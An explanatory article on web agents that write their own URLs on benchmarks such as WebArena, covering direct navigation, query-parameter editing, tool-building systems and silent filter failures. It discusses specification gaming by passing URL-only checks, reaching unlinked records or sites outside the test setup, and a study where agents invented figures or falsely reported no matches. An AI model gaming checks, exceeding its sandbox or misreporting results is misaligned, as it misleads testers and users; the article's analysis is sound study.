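# When web agents write their own URLs: direct navigation and query-parameter editing in web benchmarks

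## What does it mean for a web agent to write its own URL?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a task someone has requested in ordinary language. The model reads a description of the current page, picks one action, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it decides to stop. Most of its actions are ones a person makes with a mouse and keyboard, but many agents can also load any URL they supply, as a person does in the address bar. Sometimes an agent writes that URL itself instead of taking it from a link, and so reaches a filtered list, an admin page or a single record without going through the menus that lead there. Researchers mostly study web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. On a benchmark, writing a URL raises a question that rarely comes up in office work, which is whether the agent showed the skill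 the task was meant to test.

The full text of one task in the *WebArena* benchmark (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is "Checkout merge requests assigned to me". The task is set on GitLab, a site where programmers store and review code, and a merge request is a proposal to add changes to a project. The agent uses the account of a user named byteblaze. *AgentGym* (2024), a collection of environments for training agents, includes the opening observation for this task: the title of the projects page, its URL, the objective, and a numbered list of page elements that includes a "Dashboard" link, a button with a closed menu and a search box.

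From there an agent could follow the route in GitLab's *Merge requests*, a help page for users. It clicks "Merge requests" at the top right, picks "Assigned to you" from the menu that drops down, and stops. Or it could issue a single command and stop:

`goto [http://gitlab.com/dashboard/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze]`

(Both runs are illustrations pieced together from GitLab's documentation, not logs. A log of this kind, with every observation and action in order, is a trajectory.)

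Both runs end on the same list. In *Missing documentation*, a request on GitLab's own issue tracker, a contributor says that GitLab's button links to a URL of exactly this form. So the agent that types the URL has written the same link that the other agent clicked, and WebArena's checker for this task checks only the agent's final URL.

A constructed URL is an address that the agent composed or changed itself, and direct navigation is loading one instead of clicking, typing and filtering in the page. Constructed URLs differ in how much the agent has to invent. *WebOperator* (2025), which describes an agent that searches over several possible next steps, reproduces the GitLab dashboard with each link's address written out, including `/dashboard/issues?assignee_username=byteblaze`. An agent that has seen this address and changes it to `/dashboard/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`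 has produced an edited URL. The observation in *AgentGym* shows link labels without their addresses. An agent that typed the same URL there, without having seen a similar one anywhere on the site, would have produced a guessed URL. Because the two URLs are identical, the trajectory is needed to determine whether the agent edited or guessed.

### What an address holds, and what it leaves out

The address below is adapted from one in a GitLab forum thread, *What is GitLab's version of GitHub's per-user list of opened issues?* It replaces the original username with WebArena's and adds a fragment at the end, of the kind GitLab's "Skip to content" link uses.

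`https://gitlab.com/dashboard/issues?sort=updated_desc&state=opened&author_username=byteblaze#content-body`

| Part | In this address | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the protocol the browser uses |
| Host | `gitlab.com` | Picks the server |
| Path | `/dashboard/issues` | Picks the page on that server |
| Query string | `sort=updated_desc&state=opened&author_username=byteblaze` | Passes settings to the page as name=value pairs, called query parameters |
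| Fragment | `#content-body` | Points to a place within the page; the browser keeps it and does not send it to the server |

People also edit query strings. In one thread, someone wanted a list of the issues (bug reports and requests) that a particular user had opened. A reply suggested switching the dashboard filter from assignee to author, and gave two URLs that differ in little more than one parameter name. The questioner then posted the author URL with a different username and said it was what they wanted.

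When a site keeps search terms, filters, sort order and page number in the query string, the server can build the list from the URL alone, with no memory of earlier clicks. The user can then bookmark the list, reload it, return to it with the back button or send it to a colleague. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) includes a prompt for a GitLab assistant that works through software tools and doesn't need a browser. The prompt still instructs the assistant to finish any listing task with a clickable GitLab URL that shows the same results, and it supplies patterns such as `/-/issues?label_name[]=bug` for issues with a given label. The assistant constructs this URL for the user, who can open the live list and check the work.

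But much of what a person sees on a site is not in the URL. Some of it depends on the session, the server's record of one visitor, which the browser identifies with a small stored token called a cookie. WebArena logs its agents in with a previously saved cookie, so the path `/dashboard/todos` opens byteblaze's to-do list but would open a different list with another user's cookie. Shopping baskets usually depend on the session too. Writing a URL therefore cannot change which user is logged in, and it normally won't add items to a basket.

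Other state exists only in the code running inside the page. In the *AgentGym* observation, the closed menu appears as a button marked `expanded: False`, and no URL on the site opens it. No URL brings up a half-written comment either. Developers can put some of this state in the URL. OpenStreetMap, for example, keeps the position and zoom of its map in the fragment. What an agent can reach by typing a URL therefore depends on decisions each site's developers made, mostly with bookmarks and back buttons in mind.

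An agent also can't do everything by loading an address. Each request a browser sends to a server uses one of several methods. A GET request asks for a page and, by convention, changes nothing on the server. A POST request carries data for the server to act on, such as a filled-in form. Typing an address sends a GET request. An agent can therefore open `/projects/new` on GitLab directly, but it gets an empty form, which it must fill in and submit to create the project.

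Agent builders rely on this convention. *WebOperator*'s search must distinguish steps it can undo from those it can't, so it flags a logged-in user's click on an active button as potentially destructive unless the label suggests something harmless, such as "search" or "export". It treats clicking a link or loading a URL as safe. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but nothing enforces it. A careless developer can build a site where opening a URL deletes a record, even if the agent typed the URL itself. A request's HTTP method is easy to log, however. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a reworked version of WebArena, records the URL, method and response status of every request, and ServiceNow's *Network Event Based Evaluation* explains how a checker can test for arrival at a page separately from the contents of a submitted form.

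### The benchmark

WebArena matters here because it gives the agent an address bar and includes tasks built around navigation. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories to decide which kinds of site to include, then hosted working copies themselves. Live sites change from day to day and block automated visitors, which would make comparisons between agents unreliable. A tester can return a hosted copy to the same starting state by restarting it.

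| Site | Software | Contents | Tasks on this site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products | 187 |
| Shop's admin panel | Magento's admin portal | Adobe's sample data, from a shop owner's account | 182 |
| GitLab | GitLab | 300 repositories, over 1,000 accounts | 180 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | Northeastern United States | 109 |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts | 106 |
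| Wikipedia | Kiwix, an offline reader | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 | none |

The task counts come from the results page of *WebTactix*, a recent agent, which lists the remaining 48 tasks as spanning several sites. There is also a calculator, a scratchpad and a set of user manuals.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and each yields 3.3 tasks on average. Under the benchmark's guidelines, a good task should take more than one or two actions. The merge-request task arguably falls short of this, since even the menu route takes only two clicks before the agent stops, and the `goto` route takes one action.

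Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into three categories. Information-seeking tasks require an answer in words ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"). Site-navigation tasks, such as the merge-request task and "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating", require the agent to reach the right page. Content and configuration tasks require the agent to change something, such as by creating a forum post or deleting a scammer's reviews. Direct navigation can complete a site-navigation task if the page has its own URL. In an information-seeking task, it can open the page that holds the answer, but the agent must still read the answer correctly. In a content or configuration task, it usually gets the agent only as far as the form.

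At every step, the agent receives the current URL, the open tabs and the content of the active tab. Testers choose whether that content arrives as a screenshot, as HTML or as an accessibility tree, a compact text outline of the page's elements that browsers also produce for screen readers. The URL is included with every format, so an agent that applies a filter by clicking can see how the query string changes.

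The actions fall into a few groups:

- on the page: click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, or do nothing;
- on tabs: open, close, or switch to another;
- on addresses: `goto`, which loads any URL the agent supplies, and `go_back` and `go_forward`, which move through the browsing history.

A `stop` action ends the run and returns the answer, if the task requires one. The instructions to the baseline agents describe `goto` as "Navigate to a specific URL" and put no limit on which URL. They also point to a homepage that lists the available sites. Zhou and colleagues, however, define site navigation as moving through pages using "interactive elements such as search functions and links". Much of the later disagreement over constructed URLs starts from this mismatch between a definition that suggests clicking and an action list that also permits typing a URL.

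In 2023, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for five computer science students who tried one task from each of 170 templates. *WebTactix*, which runs on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, has since passed 594 of the 812 tasks. Its reported success rate of 74.34% leaves out 13 runs without a valid outcome; the rate over all 812 tasks is 73.2%. In November 2026, Steel.dev's public leaderboard still ranked *WebTactix* first with a result from that February, ahead of OpAgent at 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent at 71.2%. DeepSeek has since released successors to the model, so the record probably understates what the newest models could do.

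Scores on the benchmark's successors are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which applies different checks. On *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications, the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 37.0% with a limit of 50 steps. None of these scores separates tasks the agent passed by clicking from tasks it passed by typing a URL.

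### Where a constructed URL can lead

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective, such as a checker's condition for a pass, without achieving what the people who set the objective wanted. For example, a program told to make all of a project's tests pass is gaming the specification if it deletes them.

Whether direct navigation counts as specification gaming depends on the objective and on where the URL leads. If a user wanted to see their merge requests, an agent that opens the page directly gives them that. But a tester who wanted to know whether the agent can find its way around an unfamiliar menu learns very little from this. Constructed URLs can lead to any of the four destinations below, whether the agent edited an existing URL or guessed one.

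The mildest is a filtered view, where the agent uses the query string to narrow or reorder a list the site already offers. The merge-request address is an example, as are the label and assignee patterns in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. The agent could reach the same list through the site's own filter controls, so writing the URL skips some operations but gives it no extra information.

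An agent can also go straight to a known page deeper in the site by changing the path, perhaps without editing any query parameter. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of long and tedious web tasks, gives its agents a tip for finding one person's posts or comments on the forum, which is to visit `reddit.site/user/<user name>`. It is hard to call this a dodge when the benchmark supplies the pattern. Its tips for GitLab mostly describe which button to click, for instance to set a status message, so even a single prompt can mix URL patterns with clicking instructions.

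A constructed URL can also reach a page or record with no visible link. Sites commonly number their records. GitLab's issue URLs, for example, end in `/-/issues/<id>`, so an agent that has seen issue 30 can request issue 31 without knowing whether anything on the site links to it. Often the record is on the next page of a list, and the agent would have found it with two more clicks. In other cases, the site's designers never meant to offer the page to this user, and the only barrier is access control, the server's check on what the logged-in user may see or change. The agent can't tell from the URL alone which case applies.

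Last, the address may be outside the test sites. WebArena's copies run on the testers' own machines, but `goto` accepts any string. It can also be hard for an agent to tell whether an address belongs to a test site. In *WebOperator*'s example, the GitLab copy is at `127.0.0.1:8023`, which means the local machine, but the *AgentGym* observation shows the URL as `http://gitlab.com/`, the name of the public service. An agent that adds a path to that URL may reach the local copy or the real GitLab, depending on how the testers have set up the names and the network.

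## How does an agent know which URL to write?

The `goto` action loads any URL the agent supplies, but to write a useful one, the agent has to know which paths and query parameters the site accepts.

An agent can work out which URL to write from its model's training data, URLs it saw earlier in the run, hints in its prompt, or tools built from an earlier exploration of the site. It often combines these sources, for instance by recalling a path and taking the username from the prompt.

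### Training data

GitLab and Magento each run on thousands of sites, and many manuals, forum threads and bug reports on the open web contain their URLs. A model trained on web text therefore probably knows the common paths before it opens the site. For example, ServiceNow's tutorial for WebArena-Verified uses the task "Open my todos page". An agent can recognise GitLab from the page's title and menus, recall that GitLab keeps the to-do list at `/dashboard/todos`, add that path to the host from the current URL, and load the result. The agent has never seen that path on this site, so the URL is a guess, but it is fairly safe because GitLab uses the same path on other installations.

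A URL remembered from the real GitLab has the wrong host for a benchmark's copy, which has a local address. To work around confusion over these addresses, *WebChallenger* (2026), a general-purpose web agent, replaces each test site's URL with the real site's URL in everything the model receives, then reverses the swap in the model's output before the browser loads anything. The model can therefore write a full URL from memory and still reach the test copy.

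Memory is less dependable for exact parameter values. One WebArena task is "Check out the most recent open issues", but its original reference URL contained `sort=created_asc`, which puts the oldest issues first. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent that works from screenshots, changed the value to `sort=created_date` as one of its corrections to 71 tasks. `created_date` doesn't indicate a direction, and someone who had seen GitLab's `updated_desc` would more naturally write `created_desc`. The people who hosted the site and wrote the task picked the wrong value, so a model working from memory could too.

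### URLs from the same run

An agent that has already opened one filtered list has less to remember, because WebArena shows it the current URL at every step. Suppose the task is to list the issues in a project that ask for help, and the agent has just clicked the label "bug" on the project's issue page. The URL now ends like this:

`/a11yproject/a11yproject.com/-/issues/?label_name%5B%5D=bug`

To get the list it wants, the agent can:

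1. Compare this URL with the one before the click. The query string is new and ends in `bug`, so `label_name%5B%5D` must be the parameter for labels.
2. Leave the parameter name alone. `%5B%5D` is how a URL writes a pair of square brackets. This is percent-encoding, which replaces awkward characters with a percent sign and a code.
3. Replace `bug` with the label it needs, `help wanted`, and write the space as `%20`.
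4. Load the result, `/a11yproject/a11yproject.com/-/issues/?label_name%5B%5D=help%20wanted`, and check that the page shows the new filter.

The agent could get everything from the old URL except the label's exact name. In another project on WebArena's GitLab, the label for bugs is `type: bug 🐞`, which is encoded in the URL as `type%3A%20bug%20%F0%9F%90%9E`. An agent that reused `bug` from a different project would set the correct parameter to the wrong value.

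Changing a parameter's name takes more inference than changing its value. An agent that has the URL for merge requests assigned to byteblaze, which contains `assignee_username=byteblaze`, can get the ones awaiting byteblaze's review by writing `reviewer_username=byteblaze` instead. The old name suggests a pattern, but the agent must supply the word "reviewer". But some values follow no pattern. GitLab lists issues without labels under `label_name[]=None`, which an agent wouldn't learn from URLs that contain ordinary labels.

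Sometimes an agent can't work out another page's URL from the current one. *Web Agents with World Models* reproduces an observation from Magento's admin panel in which the current URL ends in `/admin/admin/dashboard/` and the menu links have labels but no visible URLs. An agent looking for the list of customers might replace the last word and try `/admin/admin/customers/`. But in a network log from ServiceNow, the customer list is at `/admin/customer/index/`.

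### An encoded filter in Magento

Magento can also put parameters in the path, as alternating names and values. Inchoo's *What is base64 encoding and how can we benefit from it*, an old post for Magento developers, gives a shopping-cart URL in which `product/93` identifies the product and `uenc` introduces a complete second URL. The second URL's slashes would look like separators in the first, so Magento converts it to base64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 characters, mostly letters and digits. According to Inchoo, Magento does the same with the filters that a shop owner types above the columns of an admin grid, a searchable table of records.

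Say the shop owner wants all reviews with "good" in the title. On the page, this means opening the list of reviews from the marketing menu, typing "good" above the title column and pressing the search button. An agent that wants to write the URL has to do the following (the field name and path are an illustration):

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the grid's path and the name that introduces a filter | `/admin/review/product/index/filter/` |
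| Find the software's internal name for the column | `title` |
| Write the filter as a name and value | `title=good` |
| Convert it to base64 | `dGl0bGU9Z29vZA==` |
| Replace characters that have a special meaning in URLs, if this page expects it | `dGl0bGU9Z29vZA,,` |

The table includes the last row because base64 uses `+`, `/` and `=`. Adobe's *URL library* documents a Magento encoder that replaces these with a hyphen, an underscore and a comma, respectively. The agent would need to know whether the grid uses that encoder or plain base64.

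Having a working URL to copy helps less here than it does on GitLab. To search for "bad" instead of "good", the agent can't just replace a word, since the word isn't visible. It has to decode the segment, change the text and encode it again, which gives `dGl0bGU9YmFk`. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters. `title=` is six bytes long, so its part of the code, `dGl0bGU9`, happens to stay the same. With a field name of another length, some characters would encode the end of the name and the start of the value together. An agent that can run code handles all this in a line or two. An agent with only browser actions has to produce the string character by character, and a single slip can change the filter or make it unreadable. (The checker in ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* has an option to decode such segments before it compares URLs.)

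Other Magento grids may have no URL to copy. ServiceNow's sample check for the order list looks for a background request to `/mui/index/render/`, which a script sends from the page at `/sales/order/`. The grid's name is in that request's query string. When a grid fetches its rows this way, the user can change the list without changing the URL in the address bar.

People face the same difficulty. ServiceNow's business software also encodes list filters as strings that users can put in a URL, and ServiceNow's *Encoded query strings* recommends building the filter in the list and copying the string from there. Anyone who writes the string by hand has to know the table, the field names and the operators.

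### Followed, edited and guessed URLs

That advice amounts to preferring a URL the site produced over one the user made up, and it works for agents too. A followed URL is one the agent reached through a link or control on the site and did not change. The agent constructs the other two kinds, edited and guessed URLs.

| URL | Example on GitLab | What the agent has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Click the "bug" label | The choice of link |
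| Edited | Change `bug` to `help%20wanted` in the resulting URL | The part it changes |
| Guessed | Type the whole filtered URL before opening any list | Path, parameter names, values and encoding |

The distinction in the table predicts reliability because an agent that writes more of a URL has more parts to get wrong. The site's own software wrote the followed URL, so its syntax is correct. An edit keeps most of that syntax and risks errors only in the part the agent changes, while a guess risks errors in every part. If a URL has five parts and an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each right, a guess at all five is right about 77% of the time and an edit to one is right 95% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that gets GitLab's label parameter right probably gets the path right too, but the gap should still widen as the number of filters grows. Consistent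 with this, *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) reports that its direct navigation fails mainly through made-up filter URLs with several parameters.

Some developers already distinguish between visited and guessed URLs in their prompts. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, uses an agent to explore sites and propose tasks, and tells it to return a URL it visited, "NOT a hypothetical or guessed URL".

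The ranking is only a tendency. How well known and how readable the address is can matter more. For example, guessing `/dashboard/todos` is probably safer than editing a base64 filter.

### Hints in the prompt

Testers can also tell the agent about the site. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives example prompts from its tests of Computer-Using Agent on five WebArena sites. This model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI wrote the prompts to make up for the model's lack of knowledge about these sites and to specify the format of answers.

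The prompts contain addresses, but few that an agent could reuse. Each gives the site's homepage and a starting URL, which in the GitLab example is already a project page. The forum prompt contains the only URL pattern with a blank to fill in, `reddit.site/user/<user name>`, which *WebChoreArena* also uses. The remaining tips mostly describe menus and buttons. For example, the tip for finding reviews in the shop's admin panel gives the menu path "MARKETING > User Content > All Reviews" but not the page's URL.

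In the forum prompt's sample task, the agent must count the comments with more downvotes than upvotes made by the author of the latest post on the Worcester forum. The agent opens the forum, reads the author's name, puts it into the URL pattern and loads the resulting URL. A hint can also supply one piece of a URL. The GitLab prompt gives the username, byteblaze, which is the value that `assignee_username` needs. OpenAI's model had no tool call for loading a URL, so it had to use the browser's on-screen controls.

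OpenAI's *computer using agent* reports a score of 58.1% on WebArena, against 57.1% for the best earlier browsing agent. OpenAI gives no score without the hints, so we can't tell whether they account for the one-point margin.

Andreux and colleagues gave Surfer 2, which passed 69.6% of WebArena's tasks on the first attempt, "lightweight, category-specific initialization prompts" loosely inspired by OpenAI's. They don't print the wording, so it isn't known whether the prompts contain URLs. The wording could matter, because they found that small changes to prompts in general moved accuracy by 5–10%.

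If an agent builds a URL from a hint in its prompt and has seen no address like it on the site, the URL strictly counts as guessed. In practice, it should be about as reliable as an edited URL, provided the person who wrote the hint checked it. Anyone classifying an agent's URLs therefore needs its prompt as well as its trajectory.

### Tools from earlier exploration

Developers can have software explore the site before the agent starts work, instead of relying on a person to write hints. *Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile of each site this way. It finds the search forms, tries candidate URLs against the real site and stores the ones that work as templates. Each template includes descriptions of its parameters and text patterns that valid values must match.

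In Skim's example, a user asks for the cheapest blue headphones under $100 on Amazon. A small language model picks the template for a price-range search sorted from lowest to highest price, then extracts the product and the maximum price. The parameter's description specifies cents, so $100 becomes 10000. Skim checks the values against the stored patterns, then builds an Amazon search URL with three query parameters: `k=blue+headphones` for the product, `rh=p_36%3A0-10000` for the price range and `s=price-asc-rank` for the sort order.

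A person reading that URL might work out that `p_36` is the price filter, but would be unlikely to guess it without seeing an example. The templates already contain such parameters, so the model only has to choose the right template and fill in the blanks. Tasks that fit no template go to an ordinary agent. If an answer fails a later check, the task also goes to an ordinary agent, which starts from the URL that Skim had reached.

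*WebChallenger* limits its exploration to 500 pages per site, 75 clickable elements per page, two levels below the homepage and 12 hours. An agent that needs a page outside those limits has to find it some other way.

### WALT

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) goes further and turns a site's functions into tools an agent can call by name. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site, an ordinary agent might take eight or more steps through search boxes and menus. With WALT, it can make one call, `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`.

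WALT builds each tool before the test begins:

1. A browser agent explores the site, opens its menus and proposes useful functions, such as searching listings or posting a comment. It may only give starting URLs that it has visited.
2. The agent demonstrates one function while WALT records its actions and the page elements it used.
3. Another agent turns the recording into a script. The script can load a URL, operate a page element, extract content or, where the page is too unpredictable for fixed steps, hand control to a language model.
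4. The same agent looks for sequences of clicks and typing that it can replace with a single URL. Its prompt suggests search, filtering, sorting and pagination as likely candidates because they typically use GET requests. It also defines the tool's inputs, including the allowed values for menus.
5. A browser agent runs the tool on test inputs. If the tool fails, WALT revises it and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. One possible revision is to undo a URL substitution that changed the result.

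Formally, WALT tries to minimise

$$\text{FailRate} + \text{StepCount} + \text{AgenticRatio}$$

where the terms are the share of tests that fail, the number of basic operations in the script, and the share of steps that need a language model. Replacing five page actions with one URL reduces the step count, while the failure rate penalises a URL that doesn't do the same job.

This process produced more than 50 tools across WebArena and VisualWebArena, a related benchmark of 910 tasks that depend partly on images. Prabhu and colleagues don't report what share of page actions the URLs replaced overall, but they do break down the nine tools for the classifieds site. The shortest scripts are those in which a URL replaced page actions, and they mostly search or sort listings. Tools that create or edit content have longer scripts, which consist largely of form-filling. Three of the nine still need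 a language model for at least one step. So URLs replace much of the work of finding content but little of the work of changing it, as one would expect from the difference between GET and POST requests. Some sites also block the substitution with CAPTCHAs or make it unreliable by showing different layouts to different visitors.

WALT scored 52.9% on VisualWebArena and 50.1% on WebArena, the highest averages in Prabhu and colleagues' comparisons, although Surfer 2 and *WebTactix* have much higher WebArena scores. Prabhu and colleagues say WALT ranks first or ties for first on every part of WebArena, but in their own results it scored 48.5% on the forum, behind four earlier agents. They also ran the agent without tools on VisualWebArena, which showed that the newer underlying model, GPT-5, doesn't account for the whole improvement. Their WebArena table has no such control, so much of WALT's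 lead there may come from the model.

The most detailed evidence comes from ablations, which are runs with parts of the system removed or swapped, on VisualWebArena's classifieds site:

| Model operating the browser | Tools | Other additions | Average steps | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | None | 7.6 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Discovered | None | 6.6 | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | None | 10.5 | 52.6% |
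| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Discovered | None | 8.3 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | None | 8.9 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Discovered | None | 6.5 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | From human demonstrations | None | 7.4 | 66.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Reader for text and images | 7.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Separate check of the outcome | 11.0 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Discovered | Both | 7.0 | 64.1% |

With GPT-5-mini, the discovered tools alone add four percentage points and cut the average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. The full system averages 7.0. These averages match the 1.3- to 1.4-fold reduction that Prabhu and colleagues report. The benefit isn't limited to GPT-5-mini, since all three models improve with tools.

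However, none of these runs isolates the effect of the URLs, because a tool combines several changes. It may load a URL, but it also uses page elements that WALT has already tested, restricts inputs to valid values and packs many actions into one call. Packing actions together can shorten a run even if the script behind the call only clicks and types. Measuring what the URLs contribute would take another run with the same tools and the URL substitution turned off.

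## What does a direct URL save, and how does it go wrong?

Suppose that narrowing a list takes ten clicks in a site's filter menus, and that an agent gets each click right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never recovers from one, it gets through all ten with probability $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. An agent that loads the filtered list directly takes one chance instead of ten. In general, a URL that has probability $q$ of being right beats $n$ clicks that each have probability $p$ when

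$$q > p^n$$

The percentages below are values of $p^n$, so they show how reliable a URL has to be before it is the better choice.

| Clicks replaced | Each click 97% reliable | Each click 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 97% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% |

The five-part guess in the earlier example has a 77% chance of success, which is slightly better than ten clicks at 97% reliability each and clearly worse than ten clicks at 99%. An edit to a single part has a 95% chance, which is better than ten clicks at either reliability but worse than three clicks at 99%. Direct navigation therefore helps most when it replaces a long chain of clicks, and it helps less as agents get better at clicking.

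The calculation probably overstates the saving, because an agent that opens the wrong menu can often see its mistake and try again. But the basic mechanism is real. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) also argues, without the arithmetic, that a click's effect depends on the page and that small errors in reading pages and acting on them accumulate as a run gets longer.

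Measured savings are smaller than the table might suggest. *WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that looks up relevant pages in a graph of the site and jumps straight to them. With Claude Sonnet 4, it averaged 8.93 steps per task, compared with 10.14 for the agent in *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which has no `goto` action. On tasks spanning several sites, it averaged 11.75 steps, compared with 14.56. But the time per task was nearly the same, at 635 seconds compared with 643. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the jumps may not account for the whole difference. WALT's step savings may also be partly due to other differences between the agents compared.

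Step counts can also mislead because an agent can shorten its runs by giving up early, and fewer steps are a saving only if the agent still completes the task. In Yang and colleagues' tests, WebArena's baseline agent averaged 6.2 steps and passed 16.5% of the tasks, while AgentOccam averaged 9.0 steps and passed 43.1%.

### SuperBrowser and the rabbits

*RunAgent SuperBrowser*, a June 2026 paper from the company RunAgent AI, treats direct navigation as a technique in its own right. Its agent, SuperBrowser, works mainly from screenshots. A vision model draws numbered boxes around the clickable elements on the page, and a language model called the Worker chooses among them.

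This design handles filter menus poorly. To search in one city with a few filters, the Worker has to open the location field, type the city, accept a suggestion, then open each filter, pick an option and apply it. At any step it can click an unresponsive element, use a box number from an outdated screenshot, or start repeating itself. According to the paper, this is the most brittle part of a task on sites with many filters. The Worker can skip these steps by calling a navigation tool with a URL.

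The paper's example is a search for young male English Spot rabbits available for adoption in Chicago. One load gets most of the way there:

`/search/rabbits-for-adoption/us/il/chicago/?breed=English%20Spot&age=Young`

The path sets the animal and the place, and the query string sets the breed and age, but nothing in this URL sets the sex. Unless the site applies that filter some other way, the list will include female rabbits, and an agent that doesn't check each listing could easily return the wrong rabbit.

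RunAgent AI gave this task to eight models, keeping the rest of the system the same:

| Worker model | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 |
| Nemotron-3-super-120b | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 |
| Ring-2.6 | 36 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 53 |

All eight found a correct listing, and the researchers checked each final answer by hand. They attribute much of the difference in calls to URLs, saying that a Worker that recognises how a site builds its addresses needs far fewer calls. They also say that the Worker with the fewest calls replaced a dozen filter clicks with a single URL load of this kind. If that was the 27-call run, it would have taken about 38 calls with clicks, or more if the clicks needed extra screenshots. That would be a substantial reduction, though the run still needed 26 calls for other steps.

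The paper's breakdown of the calls suggests a different cause for the excess. Kimi-K2.6 made 23 clicks on numbered boxes and took 17 screenshots, and the paper attributes its extra calls to repeatedly looking at pages it had already seen. GPT-5.4 avoided some of this by running scripts in the page nine times. So a model could save calls by taking fewer screenshots, whether or not it wrote any URLs.

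This is a single task, and RunAgent AI did not run any model with the navigation tool turned off, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of URLs. The logs would help, but the appendix meant to show excerpts from the Chinese models' runs contains only a placeholder. SuperBrowser's headline score doesn't help either. The paper reports 89.47% on the 66 hard tasks of Mind2Web, a benchmark built on real websites, and leaves the tests that remove one component at a time to future work. (No whole number of passes out of 66 gives 89.47%, so the score may leave some tasks out.)

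### Wrong URLs and plausible pages

The easiest failure to spot is an address that doesn't load. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of how agents fail, includes a run that starts on the homepage of WebArena's shop. The agent has to report what customers think of a Sephora brush and look up the cost of two orders. It decides it needs to go to Sephora and asks for `http://homepage.com`, which the test setup converts to `localhost:4399`, an address on the local machine. Chrome shows an error page. The agent correctly observes that the server may be down or the URL wrong, but then issues the same `goto` again.

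A wrong path can be harder to notice. In the rabbit task, one Worker tried `/illinois/chicago/`, but the site uses `/us/il/chicago/`. Another landed on a page for a different country. Both recovered after looking at the page that loaded.

Servers normally return status code 404 for a missing page and 200 for a successful request. But Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, non-existent paths on about 1,500 sites and found that 13.1% of the sites that responded returned 200. An automatic labeller classified 28 of these 172 responses as ordinary content, such as a homepage or a list. An agent therefore can't take a normal-looking page as proof that the path it requested exists. Zhang's paths were strings of 16 random characters, and a plausible guess might behave differently. For example, it could match a real page about something else.

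Mistakes in query parameters are harder to notice, because the right page can load without the filter being applied. Suppose an agent wants a GitLab project's issues labelled "help wanted" and writes `label=help%20wanted` instead of `label_name[]=help%20wanted`. If the server ignores parameter names it doesn't recognise, it returns the full list of issues. The page has the right title and the right kind of content, and the URL still contains the requested label. If the task is to count the matching issues, the agent may well report the total for the whole project.

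Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, measured this kind of failure in commercial APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. An API isn't a web page, but its server faces the same choice when a parameter is wrong. They sent these four queries to a service for finding people by job and company size:

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
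| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

All four returned status 200 and no error. The service uses `vp`, so the reasonable guess `vice_president` returns nobody. It also requires a comma in the size range, and a query with a hyphen instead returns exactly as many people as one with no size filter. The second mistake is more dangerous because an empty list might make an agent suspicious, while 160,884 results look like a successful search.

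Parameter names can fail the same way. When Li and colleagues sent five endpoints a parameter that wasn't in the endpoints' published descriptions, one rejected it and four ignored it.

Whether a malformed request fails silently depends heavily on how the service publishes its rules. Li and colleagues scored 111 malformed requests for which a machine-readable description set limits on the value, and all of them produced an error. When the rules appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. Nearly all of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them on and with which the researchers are affiliated. Websites usually publish no rules for their filter URLs, so the prose-only results are probably the better guide to what a web agent will encounter.

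Agents handled these silent failures badly. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on tasks, some of which depended on a parameter whose accepted values were barely documented. In 94 runs that ended with no results, the agent tried another value only 11 times and never found the data. In 41% of the runs it told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it made up a figure. One model dropped the filter while looking for a fix and received more than 42 million records. These rates come from tasks chosen to trigger the problem, and the same experiment produced no silent empty results on two other services.

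A valid filter can also give the wrong answer. The car-listing documentation for one of those services mentioned "used" and "new" but left out `cpo`, the accepted value for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for these cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts. The rabbit URL has a similar risk because its filters work but don't cover everything the user asked for.

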